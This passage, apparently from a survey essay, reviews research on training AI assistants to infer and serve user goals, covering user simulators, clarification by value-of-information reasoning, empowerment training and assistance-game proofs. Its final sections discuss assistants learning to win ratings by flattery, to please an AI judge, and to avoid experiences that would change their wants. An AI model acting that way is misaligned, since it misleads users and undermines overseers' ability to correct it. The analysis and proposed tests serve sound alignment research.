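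However, a user simulator can sound exactly like a person but pursue different goals if its training data doesn't include users' reasons for what they say. *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that conversation logs generally record what users say but not why, and its training adds conversations in which users reported their own reasons.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses the hidden information differently. It gives the simulated user's beliefs and goals to an "oracle" assistant, which writes good replies, and trains a second assistant to produce the same replies without that information. The training uses no ratings, but copying an informed helper has a possible drawback. In the two-plan example, an oracle that knows what the user wants carries out the right plan without asking. An assistant that copied it would also skip the question and would be right only half the time, instead of 85%. To avoid this,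 the oracle's replies would have to include questions whose answers it already knows.

### Assistants that reason at the time of use

An assistant can weigh whether to ask a question without extra training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built one from an ordinary language model in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The model proposes several descriptions of what the user may want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates possible answers, updates the weights, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time.

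In a test of household planning, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often judged that a question would add nothing and acted straight away, as the train-booking assistant did. General-purpose reasoning models didn't adapt this way. They tended to ask fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning, but they didn't get better at asking them.

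The explicit Bayesian calculation relies on a language model for the candidate wants, their weights, and the estimate of how well each action would serve them. If ordinary training on ratings has made that model tend to overrate pleasing answers, the calculation will use the inflated estimates. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did at least test with a simulated user that differed from the assistant's internal one, so the assistant couldn't succeed just by predicting itself.

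When nobody knows the user's goal, an assistant can be trained without scoring progress toward it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next. The training used only existing text, without ratings or inferred goals. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. Empowerment has the limits described earlier, but this training doesn't reward the assistant for getting high ratings.

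### Algorithms with guarantees

The experiments so far come without proofs that the trained assistant performs well. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) offer proofs for their simpler, repeated game. In each round, the person sees a goal and chooses an action, and the assistant sees that action and responds. The players have to develop a shared code that gives each of the person's actions a meaning for the assistant.

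A person with ten goals and five actions has 5¹⁰ possible tables, and an assistant with five actions has 5⁵ ways to respond, so there are about 30 billion possible codes. The algorithms avoid searching through them all by exploiting diminishing returns, since each further option adds less when the code already has many. They guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best code's reward. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

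The pair gets there faster if they agree on a code at the start. With a code, the shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds, compared with roughly 1/T^(1/4) without one. Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 with a code and 0.1 without. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a learning algorithm that seldom changes their code, so that the assistant can keep up, and few real users would do that.

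The assistant's observations matter most here. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' abstract describes an assistant that observes only the person's actions, but in their formal model the assistant also receives the reward after every round. It doesn't see θ, so it can't tell what a different response would have earned, but it learns how well its own response served the person. In the standard assistance game, including the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the assistant never sees the reward.

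So the proofs don't show that an assistant can learn to help from behaviour alone. In a simulator, the trainer can supply the reward, as the Minecraft researchers did. With a real person, someone would have to report the reward after each round, most obviously as a rating. If that rating were a thumbs-up that flattery could win, the same guarantee would apply to thumbs-ups, and the assistant would be learning to get them.

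### What does the trained assistant aim at?

A training score determines which behaviour becomes more likely, but this doesn't imply that the trained system cares about θ or calculates anything like a posterior. The AssistanceZero assistant is a small example. During training, a search used explicit predictions of the goal and the person's next action. When the researchers switched the search off after training and let the policy head choose directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. The network still had a head that predicted the goal, but the assistant no longer used its prediction to choose actions.

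Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why the score and the motive can differ. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever led it to pick up the rubbish. It doesn't strengthen anything related to the button, because the button played no part in the robot's decisions. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect rubbish. If it already wants the rubbish put away, it then has a reason to leave the button alone.

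Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the bin. He compares this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many things besides reproduction. He limits the argument to training methods of the kind used in RLHF, which directly strengthen rewarded behaviour.

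Christiano replied that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever will be rewarded should outperform trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour it. He thought the system would settle on the task only if the reward matched it perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disagreed, arguing that reward and task success usually go together early in training, so the system might come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task and is clever enough, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

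Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought this less likely when the reward always differs slightly from the task. His example was a system trained on human feedback, which can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the person will rate highest.

In goal-based training on the Minecraft game, the score is exactly how closely the building matches the blueprint, so the assistant gains nothing by thinking about the score instead of the house. A language model trained with another language model as judge is closer to Finnveden's case, since it can score slightly better by working out what the judge will accept. By this reasoning, a score that the trainer can check against the facts does more to keep the assistant from trying to please the judge than any instruction to the judge does.

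Turner's point about things that accompany reward applies even when the score is perfect. Suppose that simulated kitchen users thank the assistant only when it builds the right kitchen, and always do so then. An assistant that aims at the right kitchen and one that aims at thanks would behave identically throughout training and get the same score. They would behave differently only with real customers, who sometimes thank an assistant that has charmed them into accepting the wrong kitchen.

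A trainer can reduce this risk by including simulated users who are delighted with the wrong result and others who complain about the right one. Thanks would then no longer predict the score, and an assistant that pursued thanks would lose points. Such users would also make a good test after training. None of the experiments described here included them, so they did not measure how a goal-trained assistant behaves when pleasing the user conflicts with serving them.
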